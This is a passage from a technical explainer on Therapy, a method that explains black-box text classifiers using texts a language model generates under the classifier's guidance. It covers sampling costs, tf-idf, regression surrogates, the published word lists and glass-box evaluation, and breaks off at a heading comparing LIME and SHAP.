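An auditor who pays per query may not want to discard any texts. Importance sampling keeps every text and weights it by p(x) × D(c | x) divided by the probability that the generator writes x. If the generator is the language model itself, the weight is D(c | x). In the example, 3,000 unguided texts would include about 1,800 lukewarm ones, 1,170 enthusiastic ones and 30 about Spielberg. Multiplying these counts by their scores gives 1,080, 1,053 and 30, which are again 50%, 49% and 1% of the total. The same 3,000 queries can be reused for the negative class, with 1 − D as the weight.

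More samples can't make up for texts that the generator never writes. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the term "false zero" for a text that should have some weight in the result but gets none. Common ways of sampling from language models create false zeros by design. Nucleus sampling, which Chaffin and colleagues used for re-ranking with a setting of 0.9, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This improves readability but removes the unlikely words that might reveal a classifier's peculiarities.

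Reweighting also wastes computation when the class is rare, because most texts then have tiny weights. Sequential Monte Carlo is meant to avoid this by resampling the texts while they are still unfinished.

1. The language model starts a batch of texts, known as particles, and adds a few tokens to each.
2. The classifier scores the unfinished texts. Each text gets a weight equal to its new score divided by its previous one.
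3. The algorithm draws a new batch at random in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. The steps repeat until all the texts are complete.

If one text's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, their weights are 1.6 and 0.2, and the next batch will contain on average eight copies of the first for each copy of the second. The product of the weights over a whole text is the finished text's score, up to a constant factor. Misleading scores for unfinished texts therefore waste computation but don't bias the result if the batch is large enough. This is an advantage over methods that rely on the classifier's score for an unfinished text. The drawback is that many finished texts may share the same opening, which matters because the explanation consists of words. Several small independent batches would help.

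Recent work has mostly used these samplers to control grammar. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the method to small language models. Its target multiplies p(x) by a score for each text, as the target here multiplies p(x) by D(c | x). *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* is closer to the auditor's case, because its score comes from a complex probabilistic model instead of a fixed set of rules. The 2024 paper on twisted sequential Monte Carlo guides the unfinished texts with additional trained functions, which in effect estimate V. An auditor could train such a function on the classifier's scores and still use the real classifier for the final weights.

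*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts with one valid text, keeps the beginning up to a random point, writes a new ending, and decides at random whether to accept it. If the auditor applied this method to a classifier, with texts of equal length, they would accept every ending that raises the score. They would have a 67% chance of accepting one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. Each step takes only one query, but successive texts are similar, so the auditor would need many steps to collect varied texts.

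### Re-ranking and steering token by token

Re-ranking did well in the PPL-MCTS experiments but much worse in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who asked for positive continuations of negative openings and vice versa. Choosing the best of 50 continuations brought little or no improvement over a single attempt, while tree search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive texts and 26 for negative ones. Their language model had already been trained to write with the desired sentiment, and the value model, a by-product of that training, guided the search. The value model estimates how an unfinished text will turn out, which an ordinary classifier has not learned to do, so tree search might help an auditor less.

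The difference between the two experiments probably comes from how often the language model generates texts of the desired class by itself. If 1% of its texts belong to the class, only 40% of batches of 50 will contain one or more of them.

The remaining methods change the probability of each token as the language model generates text. The most direct way is for a classifier to score the text with each of the k most likely next tokens. This takes k × m queries for a text of m tokens, or 1,960 queries for 20 candidates and 98 tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) works this way but scores the text with its own model, a small GPT-2 trained on labelled texts. Because this model processes text only from left to right, it can reuse stored results for earlier tokens.

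*GeDi* (2020) scores all candidate tokens together. Its guide is a language model trained to write texts of a given class, so it computes p(token | text so far, class) for the whole vocabulary at once. Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities across classes gives the probability of each class after every possible token. *FUDGE* (2021) uses a future discriminator, a model that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property. An auditor could train either kind of guide on texts labelled by the streaming service's classifier. Generation would then require no further queries, but the texts would reflect the guide's imperfect imitation of the classifier.

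This auditor cannot use PPLM, because it requires a differentiable classifier and access to the inside of the language model. The method, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), computes gradients, which indicate how small changes to the language model's internal activations would affect the attribute model's output, and uses them to push the activations toward the desired attribute. According to *GeDi*, it is also slow, since every generation step takes several forward and backward passes through the model.

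Therapy can in principle use any of these methods, because Chaffin and Delaunay designed it to work with any form of cooperative generation. The table lists the number of queries to the audited classifier, with an assumed review length of 98 tokens.

| Method | Needed from the classifier | Needed from the language model | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label afterwards | Labels of finished texts | Finished texts | 1 |
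| Reweight | Scores of finished texts | Finished texts | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | Scores of finished texts | Finished texts | 1/p(c) |
| Re-rank 50 texts | Scores of finished texts | Finished texts | 50 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, scoring every 10 tokens | Scores of unfinished texts | Continuations of any beginning | About 10 |
| Score 20 candidates per token | Scores of unfinished texts | Token probabilities | 1,960 |
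| Separately trained guide | Labels for the training texts | Token probabilities | None after training |
| PPLM | Gradients | Internal activations | Not possible with queries alone |
| Tree search | Scores of finished texts | Token probabilities | 4,900 |

### What tree search costs

Therapy generates 3,000 texts for one class, which takes 14.7 million queries at 4,900 per text. This assumes a text length of 98 tokens, taken from the PPL-MCTS experiments on Amazon reviews because Chaffin and Delaunay don't report one for Therapy. At an invented price of a hundredth of a cent per query, one class would cost 1,470 dollars. If the service allowed ten queries per second, the queries would take 17 days.

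Full roll-outs also make the language model generate far more tokens, because each iteration continues the text to its end. A single 98-token review can require up to 238,000 generated tokens, compared with only 98 for unguided generation.

Chaffin and Delaunay nevertheless conclude that Therapy doesn't require much computing, because the explanations stop improving after a fairly small number of texts. Each text could still take a lot of computing. Their classifier was also a logistic regression, which scores a text almost instantly. The number of queries would matter more with a large neural network or a paid service. They published ready-made samples with their code because, they say, generating them by tree search can be computationally demanding.

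Starting with a few thousand unguided texts would be cheaper, since each takes only one query. They would provide typical texts for the common classes and an estimate of how rare the others are. Tree search could then concentrate on the rare classes and on a smaller set of extreme texts. Even 100 texts from the search would take 490,000 queries, or 49 dollars at the price above.

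## Turning the generated texts into weighted words

The generation step gives the auditor 3,000 texts per class, too many to read. Therapy condenses them into a list of weighted words by turning each text into numbers and then fitting the logistic regression.

### From texts to numbers

The numbers are tf-idf values, which stands for term frequency times inverse document frequency. For a term t in a text d,

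tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), with idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here tf(t, d) is how often the term occurs in the text, n is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain the term. This is the default formula in scikit-learn, a Python library, as its *Feature extraction* documentation explains. Chaffin and Delaunay don't give a formula, but they built their glass-box classifier with scikit-learn, and the fragments in their word lists match the way it splits texts. By default, it splits words at apostrophes and drops single-letter pieces, so "don't" becomes "don" and "we've" becomes "we" and "ve".

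If 135 of the 6,000 texts contain "refund", its idf is ln(6,001 / 136) + 1 = 4.79. A word that occurs in every text has an idf of 1, the lowest possible value. The software then divides each value in a text by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long texts don't get larger numbers overall. If that root is 25 and "refund" occurs once in the text, the word gets a value of 4.79 / 25 = 0.19.

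The collection also determines which words can receive a weight, as *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) notes in an analysis that uses the same formula. If none of the 6,000 texts mentions Spielberg, the regression has no weight for his name. That is different from a weight of zero, which would be evidence that the name doesn't matter.

### Fitting the regression

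For two classes, the regression computes z, a constant plus the sum of each word's weight times its tf-idf value, and turns z into a probability as before. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise

½ × Σ w² + C × Σ loss

The loss of a text is −ln of the probability that the regression gives to the text's class. The other term is an L2 penalty, which penalizes large weights. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the software applies this penalty by default, with C = 1. Chaffin and Delaunay don't mention changing this setting.

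The news data has four classes, so each word has four weights, one per class. Adding the same amount to all four would leave the predictions unchanged, so a weight only shows how strongly a word indicates one class compared with the others.

The regression uses the search's target class as each text's label, which isn't always the class that the classifier assigns. If a search for a positive text produces one that the classifier scores at only 0.3 for positive, the regression still counts it as positive. The auditor can find and discard such texts by querying the classifier once per text.

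### Why the language model cancels out

The language model influences every generated text, so it may seem surprising that a regression on these texts could recover anything about the classifier alone. Under exact sampling it can. The probability of text x among the samples for class c is p(x) × D(c | x) / p(c). If the auditor mixes equal numbers of samples for classes c and c′, the odds that x came from c are

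p(x | c) / p(x | c′) = D(c | x) / D(c′ | x) × p(c′) / p(c)

The factor p(x) appears above and below the line and drops out. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of c = ln(D(c | x) / D(c′ | x)) + ln(p(c′) / p(c))

The last term is the same for every text, so the regression can absorb it into its constant. Statisticians compare any two sets of samples in the same way. *NAS-X* (2023) derives the general form, in which a model trained to tell the sets apart learns the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant. The constant depends on the relative sizes of the sets, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that it is zero when the sets are the same size. Here the term with p(c) remains because the two classes may not be equally common in the language model's output.

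The three texts from the sampling example illustrate the cancellation numerically. The counts are expected values for 3,000 exact samples per class.

| Text | Positive samples | Negative samples | Log-odds in the samples | Classifier's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was fine, I suppose" | 1,498 | 2,581 | −0.54 | 0.41 |
| "I loved every minute" | 1,460 | 419 | 1.25 | 2.20 |
| "Spielberg at his best" | 42 | 0.1 | 5.96 | 6.91 |

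The last two columns differ by 0.95 in every row. A language model with different tendencies would change that number, but not the differences between the texts.

However, p(x) still determines where the fit is accurate. In about nine out of ten cases, the auditor would see 42 copies of the Spielberg text in the positive samples and none in the negative samples, and could hardly tell a classifier score of 0.999 from one of 0.99.

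The language model also matters when a weighted sum of words can't reproduce the classifier. *NAS-X* relies on a sufficiently flexible model to learn the ratio, and a regression over single words is not very flexible. Suppose the word "long" lowers the classifier's score in film reviews but raises it in reviews of phone batteries. The regression has only one weight for "long", and its sign will depend on whether the language model mostly writes about films or phones, even though the classifier is the same.

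### What changes when a search picks the texts

Therapy doesn't sample exactly. Let h(x, c) be the factor by which the search over- or under-produces text x when it aims for class c. The log-odds then become

ln(D(c | x) / D(c′ | x)) + ln(h(x, c) / h(x, c′)) + constant

The middle term disappears only if the searches for the two classes distort the distribution in the same way. There is no reason to expect this, since each search favours the texts that score highest for its own class.

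Suppose texts beginning with "The game" have an average positive score of 0.62 and texts beginning with "The phone" average 0.60. Under exact sampling, this difference amounts to 0.08 in log-odds. A search that measured both averages correctly would always choose "game" over "phone" for the positive class and the reverse for the negative class. The two words would then separate the classes perfectly, and only the regression's penalty would keep their weights finite. With 50 noisy visits per token, the search would be less consistent, but it would still exaggerate the difference.

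A list that only ranks words can still be useful despite this exaggeration, if it affects all words about equally. But the exaggeration makes the weights a poor measure of how much each word moves the score. It also makes the estimation less reliable. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which ratios estimated this way were severely biased when the two sets differed in size or hardly overlapped. Therapy avoids unequal sizes by generating 3,000 texts per class, but it deliberately reduces the overlap by looking for texts that are as stereotypical as possible.

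If the classifier returns scores, a fairly simple remedy is for the auditor to fit a linear model to the classifier's log-odds, ln(D / (1 − D)), for each generated text, instead of predicting the target class. Game texts and phone texts would then get nearly the same values however often the search produced them. The search would still determine which texts the model is trained on, and hence where it is accurate, but no longer the values it is trained to predict.

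### What filters out the common words

Chaffin and Delaunay use tf-idf to filter words as well as to turn them into numbers. They argue that, because p(x) is the same for every class, computing tf-idf over all the texts filters out words that are frequent because of the language model or frequent in several classes. In the French version, they also conclude that the remaining words are due to the classifier's part of the distribution.

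The formula doesn't support this, because idf depends on how many texts contain a word, not on which classes those texts belong to. The following counts are invented.

| Word | Positive texts | Negative texts | idf | Log-odds for positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,900 | 2,900 | 1.03 | 0 |
| love | 2,400 | 600 | 1.69 | 2.8 |
| time | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.69 | 0 |
| refund | 15 | 120 | 4.79 | −2.1 |
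| Tuesday | 67 | 68 | 4.79 | 0 |

"Love" and "time" get the same idf, although only "love" distinguishes the classes. "Tuesday" gets a much higher value than "love" and distinguishes nothing. Even "the" keeps a value of about 1. (In the textbook formula, which leaves out the final + 1, it would drop to almost 0, but "love" and "time" would still be tied.)

The regression filters out words like "time". Knowing that a text contains "time" doesn't help predict its class, so the penalty keeps the word's weight near zero. Chaffin and Delaunay's conclusion is therefore partly right, but for a different reason from the one they give, and it holds only for words that are equally common in all classes.

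The software may also have first removed stop words, such as pronouns and articles. That would explain why the lists contain "don" and "didn" but no "they", "you" or "not", although both of the published negative reviews are full of "they". The manual warns that fragments can remain after this step, because a stop-word list may contain "we've" but not "ve". Chaffin and Delaunay don't mention a stop-word list, so this is only a guess.

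Tf-idf does affect how strongly the penalty shrinks each word's weight. A word with a larger value needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution to z. Without a penalty, a high idf would therefore push a rare word down the list. With a strong penalty, a high idf pushes the word up, because small weights add little to the penalty and so shrink less. But the penalty also shrinks the weights of rare words because few texts provide evidence for them, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the regression uses one word at a time, C = 1, and a square root of 25 for every text.

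| Texts with the word, in the class and outside it | idf | Log-odds in the counts | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 700 | 2.26 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 120 and 15 | 4.79 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 7.21 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The common word gets more than three times the weight of the rarest one, although the rarest one is a much better sign of the class. An auditor looking for an odd but powerful feature, such as a director's name, should therefore look beyond the top 20 words. A weaker penalty would move rare words up the list, but also more words that are linked to the class only by chance in the sample.

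### Words that accompany a real feature

A word can be more frequent in one class even though the classifier ignores it, because it tends to occur together with a word that the classifier does use. Suppose that the classifier reacts to "refund" but not to "warranty". "Refund" occurs in 120 negative and 15 positive texts, as above. "Warranty" occurs in 60 negative and 10 positive texts, since people who want their money back often mention the warranty. Its log-odds for the negative class are

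ln((60 / 2,940) / (10 / 2,990)) = 1.8

compared with 2.1 for "refund". Anyone who went by frequencies alone would conclude that the classifier treats both words as signs of a bad review.

A joint regression can do better because it fits all the weights at once, so each weight describes a word's effect when the other words stay the same. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* calls this conditional dependence, while the simple counts measure marginal dependence. To separate the two words, the regression needs texts that contain one without the other.

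| Text contains | Negative texts | Positive texts |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" and "warranty" | 57 | 7 |
| "refund" only | 63 | 8 |
| "warranty" only | 3 | 3 |
| neither | 2,877 | 2,982 |

Among the texts with "refund", negatives outnumber positives by about eight to one, whether or not the text also contains "warranty". Without "refund", "warranty" is equally common in both classes. If we record only whether each word is present and leave out the penalty, the joint weights are about 2.1 for "refund" and 0.03 for "warranty". The regression correctly gives "warranty" almost no weight, but this estimate is uncertain. Only 18 of the texts with either word are positive, and the standard error of the weight for "warranty" is about 0.46, so the data are still compatible with a true effect of 0.9 in either direction.

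Suppose that "warranty" occurs in exactly the same texts as "refund", but the classifier ignores it. Weights of 2.1 for "refund" and 0 for "warranty" fit the data as well as the reverse, or as 1.05 for each. The L2 penalty favors the even split, because 1.05² + 1.05² is about 2.2 while 2.1² is about 4.4. "Warranty" therefore gets the same weight as "refund", and "refund" drops down the list because its weight is halved. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other, but it may drop the wrong one.

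The scikit-learn tutorial shows the same problem in wage data from a 1985 survey, where age and years of work experience rise together. Refitting the model on different parts of the data with almost no penalty made the weights for age and experience vary a lot, and whenever one was positive the other was negative. Leaving out age made the weight for experience much more stable. With a stronger penalty, both weights became positive and smaller. An auditor can check for this problem by refitting the regression on random subsets of the generated texts. If the weights for "refund" and "warranty" vary widely in opposite directions, the texts don't contain enough information to separate the effects of the two words.

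Joint fitting also fails if the feature the classifier uses isn't in the vocabulary. For example, the classifier might react to exclamation marks, which the default settings discard. Words that often occur in excited sentences would then get the weight instead, and adding more text wouldn't correct this.

The auditor could fill the nearly empty cells of the table by asking the language model for more texts that mention a warranty but no refund. A more direct check is to remove the word being tested from a text and query the classifier again.

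### The published word lists

Chaffin and Delaunay publish the top words for each class of their two classifiers, along with two sample texts per class. There are 20 words per class, except for science and technology, which has 24. The table sorts all 124 words by what a reader can tell about them without further tests. This sorting is a judgement, and a word in the column of plausible features may still be one the classifier ignores.

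| Class | Plausible features of the task | Fragments | Source unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | great, love, good, fun, works, easy, happy, awesome, nice | ve | years, people, lot, friends, life, world, things, heard, including, family |
| Amazon, negative | money, bad, work, wrong, problem | don, doesn, didn, isn | idea, device, thing, guess, back, buy, fact, time, phone, point, thought |
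| News, world | country, city, party, killed, president, police, military, dead, missing | none | people, man, family, agree, wrong, general, children, sex, working, woman, days |
| News, sports | game, season, play, team, field, games, title, won, playing | didn, wasn | time, back, guy, night, left, 12, saturday, great, day |
| News, business | money, buy, deal, pay, worth, business, trade, store, price | doesn, don | care, things, car, biggest, interested, month, compagny, happened, kind |
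| News, science and technology | phone, internet, system, video, online, version, pc, computer, information | ve, ll | idea, make, life, understand, found, 13, thing, lot, hard, issue, people, work, future |

By this count, 50 words are plausible features, 11 are fragments, and the source of the remaining 63 is unclear. The lists would be good enough to guess what each classifier is for, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it has learned a spurious feature, which would probably end up in the last column among dozens of harmless words.

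The fragments in the negative Amazon list all come from negated verbs and may well be real features, since a customer who writes "it doesn't work" is complaining. Negation probably also explains why "works" is on the positive list and "work" on the negative one, although a list of single words can't show the connection. The reason "ve" and "ll" lead the list for science and technology is less clear. The classifier may have learned to associate a chatty style with technology news, or OPT-125m may generate more conversational text when the topic is computers.

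"People" is among the top words for both world news and science and technology, so it must be less typical of sports and business. A journalist might have expected this for world news, but probably not for technology. One sample text for the technology class includes a claim that the world needs more people in a new age of technology, followed by a passage about a mobile game called "Gangster". A few hundred similar texts would be enough to put "people" on the list.

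The other news samples are just as uneven. One world text describes a luxury home in Dubai as an airport and the capital of Abu Dhabi, and the other is about American spying on allied countries. The sports texts discuss an ice hockey player who won the Stanley Cup as a rookie and a basketball team on a winning streak. One business text is a forum post about investment fraud, and the other gives the average price of a house as a billion dollars. These factual errors don't matter much because the classifier's predictions depend on wording rather than accuracy.

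These samples contain many specific terms that look like strong signs of their class, such as "NHL", "NBA", "Pentagon" and "Iraq". None of them made the top 20, while "guy" and "time" did. "Boring" is also missing, though it occurs twice in one of the negative reviews. One would expect this from a penalty that favours common words, but the classifiers may also give these terms less weight than a reader would.

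It is unclear why the misspelling "compagny" ranks so high. If OPT-125m generated it often, the cause is either the language model's own tendency or something that the classifier scores highly. It could also be a typing error in the paper.

The two negative reviews illustrate how hard it can be to separate the words the classifier uses from words that merely accompany them. One review complains about a boring experience and about people who only want to make money. The other is the complaint about a phone, which mentions a refund and a warranty. Eight of the 20 top words occur in both texts: "don", "money", "doesn", "idea", "work", "thing", "back" and "buy". Two hand-picked samples don't prove much, but if these words keep occurring together in the other 2,998 texts, the regression has few texts from which to learn which of them the classifier uses. Some may just be words that OPT-125m often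 generates in complaints.

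## Testing the word list on a classifier whose weights are known

The published word lists don't show whether words like "time" and "people" affect the two classifiers at all. This can be checked definitively because both are glass-box classifiers, whose weights Chaffin and Delaunay could read. Therapy could only send the classifiers texts and receive scores.

### Why a real black box can't be used

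*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes a contradiction in testing explanations on a real black box. The test requires the true importance of each feature, but if researchers could extract that, the model wouldn't be a black box and nobody would need the explanation.

Guidotti (2021) points out in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* that two explanations can lead to the same decisions and still differ in content. Fidelity, which requires only the classifier's labels, is therefore not an adequate substitute for comparing the word list with the known weights. For example, if "refund" and "warranty" always occur together, a surrogate can put all its weight on the wrong one without losing any fidelity.

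One could also construct the data so that the relevant words are known. *GECOBench* (2024) alters the gendered words in sentences so that only those words distinguish the classes, and treats them as the correct explanation for any classifier trained on the sentences. But a classifier might rely on "she" and ignore "her", and an accurate explanation would then score lower for leaving out "her". Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem, in which a bad result may be the fault of the explanation or of the classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) likewise distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model. An explanation should be judged against the latter, even if they are spurious.

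A glass-box classifier avoids the blame problem because the right answer comes from the classifier itself.

### The two glass-box classifiers

Chaffin and Delaunay trained two logistic regressions with scikit-learn. One sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorts articles from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The reviews are fairly short and use stereotyped vocabulary, while the news articles are longer and more varied.

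A linear classifier is convenient for such tests. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses linear models partly because they assign one weight to each token and give identical results when the random seed is fixed.

Akhavan Rahnama objects to using these weights to judge local explanations because the weights are the same for every text. In a single text, a word's contribution also depends on its tf-idf value, so *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) multiplies the weight by that value. For a global explanation like Therapy's, the weights are a reasonable standard, but they don't reflect how common a word is. A director's name with a weight of 1.5 counts as much as "fun" with the same weight. That suits an auditor looking for rare oddities, but it puts Therapy at a disadvantage because its regression penalty shrinks the weights of rare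 words.

### Three tests on a small example

The weights below are invented and refer to the positive class of a review classifier.

| Word | True weight | Weight in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| love | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| easy | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| fun | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| spielberg | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| people | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| time | 0.0 | 3.0 |

**Spearman correlation** measures whether the explanation puts the important words in the right order. Chaffin and Delaunay count a word as important if its true weight is above 1, which leaves the first five words here. Ranking them by each column and taking the difference d between a word's two ranks gives

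ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of words. "Easy" and "fun" have swapped places, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Chaffin and Delaunay chose a rank correlation because LIME and SHAP return scores on a different scale from regression weights.

The result of 0.9 looks excellent, although the explanation ranks "people" second and "time" fourth. Neither word enters the calculation, because neither is important to the classifier. Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the weights, so swapping two words with weights of 1.31 and 1.30 costs as much as swapping two neighbours with very different weights. If most of the important words have weights only slightly above 1, the correlation mainly measures how well the explanation orders near-equals. Akhavan Rahnama warns that the choice of measure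 can change which of two explanations looks better. (The paper's own example doesn't show this. Calculated correctly, all three measures in it favour the same explanation.)

**Precision and recall** do take the wrong words into account. Precision is the share of the returned words that are important, and recall is the share of the important words that the explanation returns. The explanation's top five words are "great", "people", "love", "time" and "fun". Three of them are important, so precision is 3/5. Recall is also 3/5, since the list misses two of the five important words, "easy" and "spielberg". Chaffin and Delaunay calculated both measures for lists of 10 to 1,500 words and averaged them over the classes.

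The length of a word list limits its precision and recall. If a class has 110 important words, a list of 1,500 words has a precision of at most 7%, and a list of 10 has a recall of at most 9%. An auditor who plans to read 20 words should therefore look at the precision of a 20-word list rather than the whole curve.

The **replacement** test checks whether the listed words can change the classifier's decision. For each of 1,000 texts, Chaffin and Delaunay went through the top 250 words for the text's class. They replaced each listed word that occurred in the text with an important word from another class, stopping when the label changed. They reported the share of texts whose label had changed after a given number of replacements.

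If each word's value is 1, the text "a great film that people love" has z = 3.0 + 0.1 + 2.5 = 5.6. "Great" is first on the list. Replacing it with "bad" (weight −2.0) lowers z to 0.6, which is still positive. The next listed word in the text is "people". Replacing it with "money" (weight −1.5) lowers z to −1.0, and the label changes.

The second replacement worked because of the word it inserted. The classifier hardly uses "people", yet the explanation got credit for listing it. A list full of common words has many chances to insert strong words from another class, so it can do well in this test even if many of its entries are wrong. Chaffin and Delaunay observed that methods based on generated text seem to achieve more replacements, and suggest this is because such methods explain the classifier globally. It could also be because these methods' lists contain more common words. Testing removal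 and insertion separately would distinguish the two effects.

### What the classifier's guidance adds

The table shows the Spearman correlations for the unguided baseline, which fits the same kind of regression to its texts, and for Therapy's two ways of choosing the next token.

| Class | Unguided baseline | Therapy, most-played token | Therapy, highest mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
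| Amazon, negative | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| News, world | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| News, sports | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| News, business | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| News, science and technology | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

These values are modest. With a correlation of 0.49, an explanation puts two randomly chosen important words in the right order about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. With 0.31 it is about 60%, and with 0.12 about 54%. (The conversion assumes roughly normal data.)

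On Amazon reviews, guidance makes no difference to the standard version of Therapy. The baseline needs one query per text instead of thousands, so an auditor paying per query would get an equally good ranking for a tiny fraction of the price. On the news data, the average rises from 0.26 to 0.33, with most of the increase coming from science and technology.

Chaffin and Delaunay attribute the difference between the datasets to how much their classes overlap. Their language model tends not to mix positive and negative words in one text, so the two review classes are clearly separated even without guidance. News topics overlap more. For example, an article about a phone maker's profits contains words from both business and technology. Guidance helps here by producing texts more distinctive of one class.

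This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why business gains only 0.03, since the overlap between business and technology should be mutual. The most-played variant also fits this explanation poorly. It uses the same guided search, yet it falls below the baseline for three of the four news topics, and its news average is also 0.26. So guidance seems to help on news only when combined with the rule that picks the highest mean score.

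The low baseline value for science and technology may have another cause. Without guidance, the number of texts in each class depends on which topics OPT-125m happens to generate. If it rarely generated texts about technology, the regression would have had few examples of that class to fit. Chaffin and Delaunay don't report how many baseline texts fell into each class.

Some of these differences could also be due to chance. The p-values Chaffin and Delaunay report imply that the correlations cover about 110 positive and 150 negative words on Amazon, and 320 to 370 words per news topic. With 350 words, the difference between two independent correlations of this size has a standard error of about 0.07. The gain for science and technology, 0.18, is about 2.5 standard errors, and the gains for the other three topics are each less than one standard error. This calculation probably overstates the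 error from the choice of words, since both methods are scored on largely the same words, but it leaves out the randomness of text generation.

In the other two tests, too, guidance helped mainly on the news data. In precision and recall, the baseline was competitive with Therapy on Amazon but significantly worse on news. In the replacement test, Therapy did better on both datasets, with a larger gap on news.

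The two versions of the paper report identical correlations for Therapy but different results on the replacement test. In the French version, Chaffin and Delaunay reported that Therapy changed the label of almost 70% of the news texts and did about as well as SHAP. In the English version, it did significantly worse than SHAP on news, and they don't explain the change.

The paper also doesn't compare tree search with kinds of guidance that need fewer queries. Re-ranking 50 texts would need about a hundredth of the queries and would also produce stereotypical texts. If re-ranking matched Therapy's 0.33 on news, tree search would be hard to justify.

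### How many texts are needed

Chaffin and Delaunay also plotted the correlation against the number of generated texts per class. The correlation rises quickly and then levels off, so they used 3,000 texts per class for the remaining experiments.

The plateau shows that generating many more texts would help little. But it lies far below 1, so most of the remaining error isn't sampling noise. Possible causes are the choice of language model, the distortion from the search, and the regression's penalty.

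A plateau in the overall correlation is also weak evidence about rare words. If the language model mentions Spielberg in one text out of 20,000, generating 6,000 unguided texts instead of 3,000 raises the chance of seeing his name from 14% to 26%. Finding or missing one word among a hundred or more would barely affect the correlation, but that word might be the one the auditor is looking for.

The streaming service's auditor can't draw this curve because it requires the true weights. The auditor could instead split the generated texts in half, fit a regression to each half and compare the two word lists. If the lists differ a lot, more texts would help. If they agree, the auditor has probably reached the plateau, but both lists may contain the same errors.

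### How demanding the test is

Therapy's surrogate and the glass-box classifiers are all logistic regressions over words. This is the easiest case for the method because the surrogate can represent the right answer. With exact samples, Therapy could in principle recover the true weights, apart from differences in how the two models scale word counts, and reach a correlation close to 1.

The correlation reached between 0.27 and 0.49, and the published tests don't show which step kept it from being higher. An additional control that fits the surrogate to real Amazon reviews labeled by the glass-box classifier would help identify the cause. If the correlation rose to 0.9, most of the loss would come from the generated texts. If it stayed near 0.5, the regression would be the weak point, and a better language model would not help much.

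Chaffin and Delaunay report no test on a neural classifier, and good results on a glass box might not carry over to neural classifiers. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the main limitation of testing explanations on interpretable models. A neural classifier may depend on word order or combinations of words, which a list of single words cannot express.

They don't report repeated runs either, although the correlations would vary somewhat from run to run because the roll-outs are random. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tests explanation methods on synthetic tables over five independent splits into training and test data. Five runs of Therapy and the baseline would show whether a gap of 0.03 or 0.05 on news is larger than the variation between runs.

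### Repeating the test in a new domain

An auditor can run a glass-box test before relying on Therapy for a new kind of text. The classifier runs on the auditor's own computer, so queries are free and only the text generation takes time. The test for the streaming service could look like this.

1. Train a logistic regression on public film reviews with star ratings.
2. Change some of its weights by hand. For example, set "spielberg" to +3, and do the same for a few words that are more common or even rarer.
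3. Run Therapy with the language model, settings and number of texts planned for the real audit. Run the unguided baseline as well.
4. Repeat both at least five times with different random seeds.
5. Calculate the precision of the top 20 words and count how often each altered word appears in a list of the length that the auditor would actually read.

The altered words show how rare a word can be before the method misses it. If Therapy finds a common word in all five runs but "spielberg" in none, a list without directors' names from the real classifier is no evidence against a bias toward particular directors. A failure is more conclusive than a success, because the service's classifier is probably harder to explain than a logistic regression.

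To get closer to the real case, the auditor can train a neural classifier on reviews with a planted shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes earlier studies that did this, one with artificial tokens and others with first names, pronouns or adjectives inserted into IMDB film reviews. First names would work for testing Therapy, but artificial tokens would not, because the language model would almost never generate them. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises the earlier studies for covering only extreme shortcuts, so the auditor should also try weaker ones, such as a name that occurs in positive reviews 70% of the time.

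If Therapy misses a shortcut planted for a neural classifier, it is again unclear which of the two is at fault, since the classifier may not have learned the shortcut. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues determine the correct explanation for images, tables and time series by removing a component and measuring how much the model's output changes. The auditor can likewise remove a planted name from reviews, and should count it as missed by Therapy only if the classifier's score changes.

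## Comparison with LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are also based on removing a word and observing the classifier's score. Both methods repeat this many times on one text and then compute a score for each word. An auditor who has texts would normally try them before Therapy.

### One sentence explained by both methods

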